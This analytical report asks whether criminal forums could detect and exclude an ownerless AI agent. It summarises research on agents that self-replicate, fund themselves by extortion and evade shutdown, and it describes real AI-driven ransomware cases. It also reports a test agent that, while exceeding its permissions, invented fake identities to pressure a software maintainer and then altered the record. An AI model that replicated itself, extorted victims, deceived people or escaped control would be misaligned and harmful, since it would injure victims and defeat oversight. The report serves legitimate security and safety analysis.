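# Could criminal communities identify and exclude an autonomous AI agent that invites crackdowns?

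## Criminal forums, ransomware programs and what an ownerless agent would be

Cybercrime for profit is a trade with suppliers and specialists, and much of its business goes through criminal forums, online message boards where offenders advertise, trade, recruit and settle disputes under pseudonyms. Its best-known product is ransomware, which attackers use to scramble a victim's files before demanding payment. They often take copies of the files too. Criminals can't go to court when a deal goes wrong, so these communities make their own rules, and they occasionally expel a member whose attack has led governments to crack down on everyone.

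AI agents raise a new question about those rules. An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it carry out long tasks on a computer. Researchers have begun to describe agents that would earn money, pay for their own servers and answer to nobody. Whether criminals could identify and exclude such an agent depends on how their communities work and on what it means for an agent to have no owner.

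### How an extortion attack passes from hand to hand

The division of labour in cybercrime developed over decades. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace its development from the 1980s, when a small number of skilled people built their own tools and broke into networks themselves. Later, a market for these tools developed. Buyers found them hard to use, so sellers began to offer help, and eventually renting out a whole service became more profitable than selling the software. Separate businesses could then handle different steps of the same crime.

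Suppose an access broker, a seller of ready-made entry to victims' networks, has a working login to a regional food distributor and offers it on a forum. An affiliate buys it. Affiliates are outside attackers who carry out intrusions under a ransomware program, a group that supplies them with extortion software and services for a share of the ransom. The affiliate moves through the distributor's network, copies what looks valuable and runs the program's software. Either the affiliate or the program's staff then negotiates with the company. If the company pays in cryptocurrency, launderers turn the payment into money that the parties can spend.

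British agencies describe much the same sequence. *Ransomware extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency, describes a "complex supply chain" and warns against focusing on particular strains of ransomware. According to the news site The Record, the paper traces the path from first entry to hard cash. In a passage reproduced by the security news site CISO2CISO, the agencies say the affiliate usually obtains and uses the access, which British law treats as a different offence from supplying the ransomware. So one attack can involve four or five parties, each of whom sees only part of it and faces different legal risks.

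Some of these parties are substantial organisations. The group behind Conti, a now-closed ransomware operation, once had between 65 and 100 salaried staff, according to *Organised Cybercrime* from RUSI, a London defence institute. Programs also have a commercial reputation to protect. *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats*, an August 2026 report from the security firm ZeroFox, points out that leading programs such as Qilin, Akira and LockBit depend on their affiliates and on negotiated payments, and that victims pay only if they believe paying will get their files back.

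Brokers find customers on forums, ransomware programs look for affiliates there, and launderers advertise. Forums also keep a record of who has cheated whom, which may be their most important service. In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus (2025) asks how an industry could grow among anonymous criminals who have good reason to distrust each other. He draws on almost 250 interviews in 20 countries with law enforcement agents, security professionals and former offenders, as well as court papers and forum archives. He looks for the answer in reputation and enforcement, and notes that people who never meet cannot use violence or intimidation to hold each other to a bargain.

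Lusthaus draws part of his theory from the economist Douglass North, who held that people find it worthwhile to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's past behavior, and belong to a small group. Criminals who meet online as strangers start with none of these conditions. Forums provide a rough substitute. Members keep lasting nicknames with a history attached and vouch for newcomers, and some forums also arbitrate complaints and take deposits that members can lose. These measures all assume that the person behind a nickname would mind losing it.

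### Why others pay for one group's attack

A crackdown here means a round of arrests, seizures, sanctions or state hacking that hits many offenders, including those who did nothing to cause it. It reaches them because police target the services that offenders share. The National Crime Agency's *Protecting the public from serious and organised crime* divides the criminal ecosystem into five pillars, four of which are shared services: infrastructure, financial services, initial access, and marketplaces and forums. The fifth is victims in the UK. When investigators seize a server that fifty groups rent, forty-nine of them may have had nothing to do with the attack that started the investigation. Police who obtain a launderer's customer records or a forum's private messages can also expose offenders who had no part in the original crime.

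Offenders also share the benefit of some governments' willingness to leave them alone while their victims are abroad. An attack that causes a diplomatic dispute puts that tolerance at risk for every offender in the country. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused such a dispute, and Lusthaus names it among those that caught the attention of "the highest levels of government".

An affiliate who attacks a hospital collects part or most of one ransom, while the resulting crackdown harms perhaps hundreds of others who had no say in the attack and gain nothing from it. If the affiliate loses less from the crackdown than they gain from the ransom, they benefit from the attack even if it damages the trade as a whole. Pollution creates the same incentive problem. It gives a community a reason to want a red line, meaning a rule against targets or conduct that its members think will provoke the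 state.

Crackdowns also change the community that would have to enforce such a rule. Europol's *Organised Crime Online* (2025) describes markets and ransomware groups that splinter and do not last as long. Users move after a takedown, but the markets they move to no longer have time to build large memberships, according to *Europol*, a summary of the agency's April 2026 assessment by the trade site Piracy Monitor. Smaller, more specialised platforms have gained ground instead. This could help or hinder self-policing, because members of a small platform may know one another better, but a bad reputation earned on one site takes longer to do harm on another.

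### Who answers for an agent

Criminals already use AI, and in nearly every known case a person can be held responsible. In the simplest arrangement, a person directs the AI step by step, asking for a fraudulent email, reading it, sending it, and then asking for the next thing. Hughes and co-authors drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages from the cybercrime underground and found roughly this kind of use among people who write code. Most of them were already skilled and used AI for jobs they had once done by pasting in other people's code or looking up a cheat sheet. A forum can treat such a user like any other member, closing their account or damaging their reputation, and the police can arrest them.

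An operator, meaning a person who sets an agent's goals, pays for it or can stop it, may instead launch an agent and leave it alone. The JADEPUFFER attack, which came to light in July 2026, was fairly close to this. An AI agent carried out the intrusion, but ZeroFox reports that a human had set up the operation and chosen the victim. An operator who leaves an agent alone may not know what it did overnight, but other criminals have little reason to accept that as an excuse. They can punish the operator for launching it, and an operator who can still stop the agent has good reason to do so under pressure.

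The situation is less clear when an agent has a front person, a human who deals with other criminals on its behalf. The front person holds the forum account, talks to customers and shows their face when asked. The rest of the community sees an ordinary member and can punish them like any other. But the front person may be a hired worker who doesn't know what the agent is doing and can't control it. Punishing them would then affect the agent only if a replacement were hard to find. If an operator is behind both, the community would do better to pursue the operator, if it can identify them.

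An ownerless agent is an AI system that acts, earns money and pays its own running costs, with no person directing it or able to answer for it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines AI and cryptocurrency, describes two ways something like it could arise. Somebody might deliberately deploy an agent to persist by itself, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its closed environment and copy itself elsewhere. The survey calls these "unstoppable autonomous agents", but an ownerless agent need not be unstoppable. A hosting company might be able to switch it off, even though there is no person behind it who would be swayed by the threat of losing money, liberty or reputation.

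It is not always clear whether an agent is ownerless or its operator has just left it alone, and the best way to tell is probably to look at who controls its money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of whether agents could fund themselves, compares two arrangements for an agent that copies itself. If each copy has its own wallet and keeps what it earns, the original developer has neither control nor profit. If the copies share a pool of funds that the developer can draw on, the developer profits and can also cut off their funding by emptying the pool. A forum could therefore gain some control over agents with pooled funds by putting pressure on the developer. If the agents had separate wallets, the forum would be punishing someone who couldn't control them, although this might still deter other developers.

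A crackdown could still affect an agent that has no owner. Nobody can arrest it, so it would avoid much of what frightens human offenders. But if it rented servers and moved money through the same criminal services as other offenders, it would lose those services when they were seized, just as the others would. This would give it a stake in the community's good behaviour only to the extent that its choices took such losses into account, and they might not.

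### An AI system that lives off cybercrime

The scenario of an AI system supporting itself by crime predates most of the evidence about it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, with introducing the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024, which treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on the same METR work, sets them apart because most dangerous capabilities make an existing risk worse, while these abilities would let a system operate entirely outside human control.

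*RepliBench*, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, breaks the task facing such a system into four parts. The system must obtain a copy of its model weights (the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model), get that copy running on other machines, secure money or computing power to keep it going, and hold on to those machines while people try to take them back. Crime is chiefly a way to get the money or computing power. Extortion victims pay in cryptocurrency, and a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't need a bank's approval.

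*Self-Sovereign Agent* notes that the agent's income has to cover its costs, and honest work may not be enough. One agent that the study mentions published over 2,000 blog posts in a week and earned about $200. That is very little for a system that needs specialised processors day and night, which helps to explain why the scenario includes fraud and extortion.

RepliBench tested the components but not the whole sequence. On 15 of 20 task families, the best of the seven models in the first round was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. The models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites and sending cryptocurrency, but all of them failed a simulated bank-style identity check. AISI concluded that models would face serious barriers in the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". An early self-supporting agent might well therefore have such an enabler,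 which this report calls a front person.

Scores then rose quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps of getting money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. AISI cautioned that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", where they would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed.

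Five months later Air and colleagues combined two of the pieces, breaking in and copying. In more than 1,000 experiments, they gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model that ran on a single data-centre processor, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, compared with 2 of 36 for Claude Opus 4, which had come out nine months earlier. (The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.) These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. In a separate trial, the copies made further copies on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The chain passed through three break-ins in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it.

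These results make some recent statements out of date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, which came out a month later, still describes replication onto outside infrastructure as out of reach, based on the 2025 RepliBench work. But the targets in the new experiments were deliberately easy, each with one known type of flaw and no defences. The researchers had also paid for the machines and instructed the agents to copy themselves. The experiments show that a model can carry out the technical part of the loop against a weak target. They did not test whether it could cover its own costs, survive a determined effort to remove it, or do business with criminals who were trying to cheat it.

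Several experts think the scenario distracts from a nearer danger. One of them, Watkins, told Live Science that the largest models need too many resources to spread in this way, and that the realistic worry is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. The point about resources is sound for the largest models but weaker for one that runs on a single processor. Hughes and colleagues go further and say that stories of AI breaking loose "seem to be science fiction", though they acknowledge that a few models have escaped closed environments in testing. They offer more telling evidence from the criminal underground, where AI had made a real difference in fraud, spam and social media bots but very little in the technical side of cybercrime.

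There appears to be no public record of an ownerless agent in a criminal market, and no public study of whether criminals could exclude one. By early August 2026, ZeroFox had seen no ready-made kit for autonomous attacks on sale in the venues it could reach. It warns that well-organised groups have every reason to keep such tools private, so their absence from the forums proves little. This warning applies even more strongly to ownerless agents, because one that passed for a human seller would leave no trace as an agent. The evidence on criminal self-policing comes from human offenders, and applying it to a machine is inference.

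### What a community would have to do

A criminal community would have to complete five steps to restrain an ownerless agent with the methods it uses on people. It could skip the first and still ban an account for a reckless attack, as it would ban anyone else's. But it would then be choosing a penalty meant to hurt a person who does not exist, and it would have little idea what to expect next.

1. Members or moderators notice that an account has no person behind it, or that the person who speaks for it does not control it.
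2. They trace the damaging attack to that account, although the broker, the affiliate and the program may each have seen only part of what happened.
3. Enough of them agree that the attack crossed a red line and that acting is worth the cost, including those who were making money from the agent.
4. They punish or pressure it in some way that changes what it does, or find a person who can be made to change it.
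5. They keep it out. That means exclusion in the full sense, which denies the agent the community's accounts, customers, tools and services under whatever name it next appears.

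## Recognizing that an account has no person behind it

Criminal forums vet newcomers mainly to keep out swindlers and undercover police. An ownerless agent that delivered what it advertised and had no connection with any police force could pass checks that a dishonest human would fail. Whether members would notice that nobody was behind the account depends on what each check measures.

### What the entry checks can establish

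Many forums hardly check newcomers at all. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, compared 23 forums and marked only five as requiring newcomers to pay, pass screening or have existing members vouch for them before joining. To distinguish forums that support serious trade from those where beginners sell each other outdated password lists, they searched for 836 aliases of indicted cybercriminals and noted where these people had done business. Forums that verified their sellers, and whose administrators stayed impartial in trade, were more likely to be among the serious ones. An agent with something valuable to sell would probably want a forum that does some checking.

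The researchers got into all five restricted forums. They paid a fee at two, had a long-standing invitation to a third and joined a fourth while registration was free. The fifth tested their knowledge of penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses) and asked why they wanted to join. They gave generic answers about commercial opportunities, which a language model could easily write.

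The team then had four simple crawlers, programs that load web pages and collect their contents, visit 20 of the forums. Forums do use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, but Campobasso and colleagues describe them as a defence against attackers and vulnerability scanners. CAPTCHAs do little to establish who a forum's members are.

The table below shows what each common check could reveal. The entries are inferences from how the checks work, since no one appears to have published a trial of them on an AI agent.

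| Check | Is it a human? | Is it competent? | Is it the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | No evidence | No evidence | Very little, since police can pay |
| Vouching by members | Only if a voucher has met the newcomer | Good evidence if a voucher has traded with them | Some |
| Test of skill | No evidence | Good evidence | Very little, since police can use experts |
| Written interview | Very little | Some | Some |
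| Voice or video interview | Some | Some | Some |
| Background check | Some, while agents are new | Some | Good evidence |
| Offline acquaintance | Good evidence | No evidence | Good evidence |

Vouching mostly records past business rather than character. Lusthaus cites the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that people judge trustworthiness by reputation, appearance and performance. Appearance counts for little on a forum where members know each other only by nickname. An agent could build up reputation and performance as anyone else does, by completing deals, and a member who had bought from it ten times without trouble could vouch for it in good faith. Requiring two or more members to vouch protects a forum against one careless or bribed member, but it does little to detect an agent, because a second satisfied customer knows no more than the first about whether a person runs the account.

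Tests of skill might even favour an agent. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* reports that The Gentlemen, a ransomware program that appeared in mid-2025, advertises on several forums for penetration testers and other technically skilled people. A recruiter who needs people to break into networks has little reason to turn away an applicant who is good at it.

It is harder to judge whether interviews would expose an agent. They are partly meant to catch undercover officers, who have a real employer to hide and legal limits on what they may do to prove themselves. An agent has no such employer, and the law would not hold it back if the interviewer demanded fresh stolen data, though an agent built on a model with strong safety training might refuse. A live call is weaker evidence of a human than it used to be. Hughes and colleagues quote a seller of faked romantic content who claimed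 to answer customers in real time with a cloned voice and occasionally to appear on video with a synthetic face. Other forum members disputed how well voice cloning works, so a call is still some evidence of a human.

Background checks test more directly whether a person is behind an account. An agent that started last month has no customers or disputes from years ago, and a moderator who asks around will find nobody who remembers it. But requiring a history also excludes young human offenders, and it works only while agents are new. It can't detect an old account that its human owner has handed over to an agent.

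Knowing someone offline is the only direct way to check that they are human. Such ties may be more common among cybercriminals than the usual picture of anonymous strangers suggests. In *Offline and Local* (2021), Lusthaus and the criminologist Federico Varese used the case of Romania to argue that cybercrime is often strongly local, with offenders who know each other in person. Even someone who went to school with a supplier, and so knows the supplier exists, can't be sure that the supplier is writing the messages.

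### Disliking AI posts is different from finding an agent

Members of criminal forums already complain about AI, and their complaints might look like the beginnings of a detection system. The best evidence comes from Hughes and colleagues, who searched CrimeBB, a collection of underground posts, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having an AI write software from plain-language requests). They kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic, two researchers analysed about 3,200, and one of the two read more than 20,000 further discussions. The team later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and drew a new sample of 575 for close reading.

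The researchers found a good deal of irritation among forum members. Some accounts were posting long, bullet-pointed explanations of basic security concepts, apparently written by chatbots, to build a reputation. One member objected that "Forums are inherently human" and that AI replies defeat the purpose of visiting one. (The researchers altered the wording of all quotations to protect the people studied.) Some forum owners had installed their own chatbots to revive falling traffic, and many members disliked those too. There were signs that owners were banning accounts that criticised them too strongly.

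WIRED reported the complaints in May 2026. Thairath Online's *Cybercriminals Complain About AI Slop Flooding Underground Forums* (2026), which summarizes the WIRED article, adds that many forum members opposed a proposed AI-powered market for stolen data because they thought it would damage trust in human-verified trading.

This hostility has a sound commercial reason. A clear, expert post used to take knowledge and time, so it was some evidence that its writer had both. Once a chatbot can produce the same post in seconds, readers learn much less about the writer from it. Drawing on the economist George Akerlof, Campobasso and colleagues describe how a market can fail when buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Buyers won't pay more for quality, so the good sellers leave, and eventually buyers expect everything on offer to be worthless. Members who make a living from their reputation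 have reason to resent anything that makes their forum more like such a market.

Yet none of this amounts to identifying an agent. In one thread that Hughes and co-authors quote, a member mocks somebody who had changed username and tone and was using AI to pose as a cryptocurrency expert. The member didn't name the person because everyone could already tell who it was. The members had recognized a particular human through the AI text, and they objected to that human's pretensions. With an ownerless agent, there would be no familiar person to recognize.

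AI-written text has also become a weaker sign that an account has no person behind it. Hughes and colleagues report that from January 2026, offenders took up AI coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did, though only those who were already skilled benefited much. Members also began using AI widely to polish their writing, and their posts became oddly similar. Many discussions on programming forums included claims that members could recognize AI-written code by its style. Even if they can, most of the accounts they identify this way will belong to human programmers using an AI assistant.

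Conversation might reveal more than style does. In spring 2025, one member wrote that a complicated question was enough to expose chatbots that handle romance scams. Those were cheap bots running on earlier models, and a forum would be unwise to rely on that test now. Activity at all hours or unusually fast replies might look suspicious, but a group of humans sharing an account or one human using ordinary automation can produce the same pattern. Making automated accounts look human to the big social media platforms is a core skill in these communities, according to the same study. That experience might help a suspicious moderator, but it also means that many human members run accounts that behave like machines.

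### What a ransomware program sees of its affiliates

A case from July 2026 suggests that closed programs may know little about the people they deal with, even though they deal with fewer people than open forums do. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found an unprotected server belonging to an affiliate of The Gentlemen. It held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies, according to ETN, a Finnish electronics publication.

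*AI-Driven Ransomware Operation Uncovered* (2026), from the trade site it-daily, describes attacks in which an AI agent did nearly all of the work. A person gave the agent the address of a company's GitLab server, where programmers store code, and a username and password that had probably come from an access broker or a collection of stolen passwords. The agent then adapted its attack scripts to the company's systems, looked for more credentials, prepared a dossier to pressure the victim and calculated how much to demand. It apparently treated all this as a training exercise, because the affiliate had described the attacks as a fictional hacking game. The AI model cost between $0.40 and $4 per company.

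This agent had an operator, who supplied the targets and could have switched it off, but The Gentlemen's administrators might see much the same things if an agent had no operator. KELA, a threat-intelligence firm that analysed the program's leaked chats, describes a central administrator who takes 10% of the ransom for managing the control panel, the encryption software, the affiliates and the negotiations. The administrator would presumably see an affiliate's logins, messages and payments, and any victims that the affiliate registered. The scripts and the AI logs were on the affiliate's own server, where the administrators had no obvious reason to look.

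The administrators of The Gentlemen may not have known about most of the attacks. The affiliate had stopped encrypting files and only stole them, so had little need for the program's main product. Only one of the roughly 30 victims appeared on The Gentlemen's leak site, where the program names victims and publishes their data. The administrators may still have known about the others, because programs often keep a victim off the site while it is negotiating or if it pays.

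A second report, from the security firm CloudSEK in October 2026, makes the blind spot clearer. It described a Gentlemen affiliate who called himself Azazel and had attacked more than two dozen organisations in six countries. According to IntelFusions' *Ransomware affiliate robbed victims and his own gang too* (2026), none of the victims he compromised with the program's tools appeared on its leak site. He published their data on his own site and kept the proceeds. ITPro's *No honor amongst thieves, as hacker betrays his own gang* explains that he too had connected an AI agent to the machines he broke into and run attacks through it. The two cases are very similar, and it is not clear whether they involve two affiliates or one.

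The program's operators had a direct financial reason to watch Azazel, since he was taking their share, but outsiders exposed him after he left a list of files open on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* reports that CloudSEK rated the skill in one of his attacks "well above standard affiliate tradecraft". Operators who noticed unusually good work from an ownerless agent would probably also attribute it to a gifted human, and they would have little incentive to inquire further while the money was coming in.

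Evidence that an account uses AI wouldn't show that it has no person behind it either, because human affiliates use AI too. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes AI-driven intrusions by affiliates of two programs. The researchers found 8,257 AI messages on seven exposed servers, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026). Leaked chats from The Gentlemen also suggest that affiliates use the Chinese model DeepSeek, although Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD* cautions that it is unclear how. Investigators may find other technical traces in the attacks, but those would at best show that an AI took part.

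### An agent that invented its own supporters

The Gentlemen affiliate's agent dealt mostly with computers. To join a criminal community, an agent would also have to deal with people deciding whether to let it in. AISI reported in August 2026 that an agent had tried something similar during a test, without being instructed to.

AISI had run its cyber challenges 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The most serious involved an open-source software project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent created an account on GitHub, which hosts such projects, and tried to get malicious code approved to solve its challenge. Scientific American reports that it researched the project's maintainers and created fake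 identities to pressure one of them. DHInsights says that it "manufactured social proof" and altered the record when caught. The maintainer refused the code.

This comes close to sham vouching, because the agent faced a gatekeeper who did not trust it and produced other apparent people to speak in its favour. On a forum where only established members can vouch, accounts made the same afternoon would not help. The tactic would be more useful where general enthusiasm in a thread influences moderators, or where an agent already had several accounts in good standing.

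AISI credits the maintainer with catching malicious code, which a careful reviewer can do without considering whether an agent wrote it. A forum moderator inspecting what an agent is selling might find nothing wrong, for example if it is a login to a company's network and the login works.

*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists took the incident as a warning about approval that depends on one person's judgement. Forums that require two members to vouch for a newcomer already address this to some extent, but the second member adds protection only if the newcomer controls neither of them.

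The incident doesn't show how well an agent would do against suspicious criminals. The agent's attempt failed, and the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off standard safety classifiers, which normally block some misuse. AISI also acknowledges, in a technical paper quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, that it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was dealing with real people. Still, the incident is evidence that a current model can invent people when a human stands in the way of its task.

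### Why a good test would still accuse mostly humans

Even if a forum found a fairly good way to detect agents, their rarity would still cause trouble. The following figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how many agents are on any forum or how accurate a test would be.

A forum has 100,000 accounts, and 1 in 1,000 is an agent. The test catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of humans.

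| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Humans | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All accounts | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,090 flagged accounts, 95 (about 1.9%) are agents. The forum would accuse about 53 humans for every agent it found. If it banned every flagged account, it would lose nearly 5,000 human members, including some of its best sellers.

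Catching more agents wouldn't help much, because even a test that caught all 100 would still wrongly flag 4,995 humans. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half of the flagged accounts to be agents, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 human in 1,050.

That standard is hard to meet even in a simpler task. Hughes and colleagues used a language model to pick out threads about AI-assisted coding and hacking. It selected 2,603 of the 97,895, and about one in five of those were unrelated. This implies that it wrongly picked roughly half a percent of the irrelevant threads. At that error rate, the imaginary forum would still accuse about five humans for each agent. Its task would also be harder, because the agents would be trying to pass as human, while nobody had disguised the threads.

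The forum could run a second test on the accounts that failed the first. If the second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, about 90 agents and 250 humans would fail both, so roughly a quarter of the remaining suspects would be agents. A third such test would raise the share to about 87%. In practice, different tests tend to misclassify the same people. Someone who writes in a second language with an AI's help, works at night and automates most of their business might fail every test a moderator could think of.

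Starting with a smaller group of suspects would help more. Suppose a program has 20 affiliates and good reason to believe exactly one is an agent. If it applied the original test to each of them, a flag would be correct about half the time. That may be enough to justify investigating the flagged affiliate or pausing their access, but not enough to be sure. A community is therefore more likely to identify an agent after an incident has narrowed the search than by screening everyone who joins.

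Accusations would also come from people who stand to gain from them. Sellers who already denounce their rivals as swindlers or police informants could also accuse them of being machines, and a wrongly accused human may have no acceptable way to prove they are human.

### Proof of personhood

The obvious remedy is to ask every member to prove that they are human. Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to show that a real person holds an account, and often that the same person doesn't hold several. In principle, they can do this without revealing who the person is. Somebody would check each member once, perhaps in person or by scanning part of the body, and issue a digital credential that records only that the check took place.

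Criminals would find it hard to accept that first check. If the forum's administrators carry it out, they learn something about each member that a nickname was meant to hide. They might sell the information or hand it over after an arrest, and police could find it if they seized the server. If a company or government carries out the check, offenders have to trust an organisation that may well cooperate with the police. A promise that the credential can't be linked to a name would do little to reassure someone who could go to prison if it proved false.

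Limiting each human to one account would cause further resentment, since offenders may keep several nicknames so that trouble in one business doesn't spread to another. Forum members who regularly defeat verification are also unlikely to trust checks that enforce this limit. Hughes and colleagues found members discussing ways around identity checks on social media sites, and using farms of mobile phones to get past limits tied to particular devices.

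These objections apply mainly to large, open forums. A closed group of ten or twenty people can insist that a newcomer meet somebody in person, or that an existing member has known them for years. It doesn't need a credential or a database for this, and it doesn't have to keep a record afterwards. Groups like this may already do so. Hughes and co-authors studied forums that anyone could join, and note that their data offer no insight into invite-only groups or larger criminal organisations, where vetting may be much stricter.

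Forums let criminals do business with strangers, and a group that deals only with people its members have met gives up much of that advantage. Check Point Research counted about 332 victims on The Gentlemen's leak site in the first five months of 2026, a volume that depends on a supply of affiliates. A program that required each affiliate to travel to a meeting would probably lose recruits to competitors with looser requirements. A small crew that attacks a few valuable targets each year could be stricter.

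Even a meeting would not rule out an agent, because a human helper who can pass a bank's identity check on its behalf can also turn up at a café. The group would still have to find out whether this person controls the work. It might ask the helper to change how the next job is done and see whether the change happens, although a cooperative agent could make the helper appear to be in charge.

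## Tracing a damaging attack to the agent

An attack that brings in the police gives a community a shorter list of suspects than screening newcomers does, and a stronger reason to examine them. But members who ask who did it are really asking three things:

- which account carried out the attack
- whether software or a person chose the target
- whether the software has an operator behind it

Suppose the attack on the food distributor from earlier leaves several hospitals without meals, and the government responds with a wave of arrests. The access broker can look up which nickname bought the login, and the ransomware program's operators can look up which affiliate registered the victim. If both records point to the same member, the community has identified the account responsible. It still doesn't know whether the member is a person or, if so, whether they picked the distributor deliberately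 or let an agent work through a batch of cheap logins.

An agent that picked its own victim may still have an operator who can switch it off at any moment. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 differed in who chose the victim. In the JADEPUFFER extortion attack, a person apparently made the choice and software did nearly everything afterwards. A large company's software chose the victim in the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

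The uncertainty also compounds with each finding. Suppose moderators are 90% sure that they have the right account. If they do, they think it 80% likely that software chose the target, and if it did, 50% likely that the software has no owner. The chance that all three findings are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%. The moderators might reasonably close the account because they are 90% sure it is the right one, but a response designed for an ownerless agent would be appropriate in only about a third of such cases.

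### Who holds the evidence

A ransomware program has the best records of who attacked whom, provided the attacker used its services. It has affiliates' logins, lists of registered victims, logs of what the attacker demanded in negotiations, and records of which wallet received the affiliate's share of the payment. It may also be able to trace the ransomware itself. Security researchers sometimes find an encryption key in ransomware that is unique to one build, so a program that gave each affiliate a separate build could work out who had received that build. None of this helps much when an affiliate steals data without using the program's tools, as the Gentlemen affiliate did.

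Forums have records of sales, disputes, deposits and which members vouched for an account, and their staff may be able to read private messages. This information can connect an account to the purchase of a login, but it includes little about what happened inside the victim's network.

No published study seems to compare these records, so the table gives a rough judgement based on what each party would normally keep.

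| Holder | Which account attacked? | Did software choose the target? | Does anyone stand behind the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware program | Good evidence, if the attacker used its tools | Very little | Some, from payments |
| Forum | Some | Very little | Some, from the account's history |
| Access broker | Some | Some, if the buyer asked for a particular victim | Very little |
| Victim | Very little | Some | Very little |
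| Police | Good evidence after a seizure | Some | Good evidence, if the money leads to a person |
| AI company | Very little | Good evidence, if the agent used its models | Some, from customer records |

The AI company's records come closest to showing what a person asked for and what the model decided by itself, but they are hard for anyone else to check. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that its Claude Code agent had done 80 to 90% of the work against about thirty organisations. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, outside experts thought this account played down the human role, though they could hardly settle the matter without the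 company's logs.

Even those logs may be incomplete. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers already split the steps of an attack among several models and vendors, so that no single company sees enough to recognise it. An agent running a freely downloadable model on rented machines leaves no records with an AI company, while one using a stolen AI account leaves records that point to the account's owner.

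Criminals can't ask victims, police or AI companies for their files, but they can read what those groups publish. A community trying to trace an attack would therefore depend heavily on its opponents, who release information when it suits them and may hold back whatever would help the community identify the attacker.

### The JADEPUFFER attack

In one such publication, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the cloud security firm Sysdig described what it believes is the first documented case of ransomware driven from start to finish by a language model. JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the attacker.

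The agent broke into a server through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It searched that server for passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, then attacked a separate production server that held a database and the settings other services needed to run. There it encrypted all 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It then deleted entire databases.

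Sysdig's case that a model was at work begins with comments in the code, which explained in plain language the purpose of each step and identified the databases that would bring the best return. Language models write such comments by default, but people rarely annotate a command they intend to run only once. The agent also responded, in sessions weeks apart, to text planted for it to find, and its responses made sense only if it had understood the words.

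The timing of one correction is probably the strongest evidence. The agent created an administrator account on the second server but failed to log in, apparently because it had prepared the password incorrectly. Thirty-one seconds later it sent a new set of commands that deleted the broken account and rebuilt it by a different method, and the next login worked. A person would have needed to read the error, find the cause and write about 15 lines of code in that time. Sysdig recorded similar corrections elsewhere among more than 600 separate sets of commands.

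The extortion was badly done. The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved or sent it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. According to comments in the code, the agent had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

Sysdig couldn't determine why the ransom note contained its particular Bitcoin address. The address is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which appears throughout the text that language models learn from. It is also a working wallet, with 737 confirmed transactions and about 46 bitcoin received. The model may have reproduced the address from memory, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger. Or the operator may have supplied it because they control the wallet. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware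 operation* calls the first explanation likely, but Sysdig left both open. A forum that traced the ransom payment could therefore accuse someone who had nothing to do with the attack.

### Who stood behind JADEPUFFER

According to Sysdig's report, the evidence points to an autonomous agent "rather than a human operator". Clark qualified this in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, saying that a person had set up the operation, provided the servers behind it and chosen the victim. The agent had also logged in to the victim's database with an administrator's password that it had not found there, which suggested that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports the same clarification.

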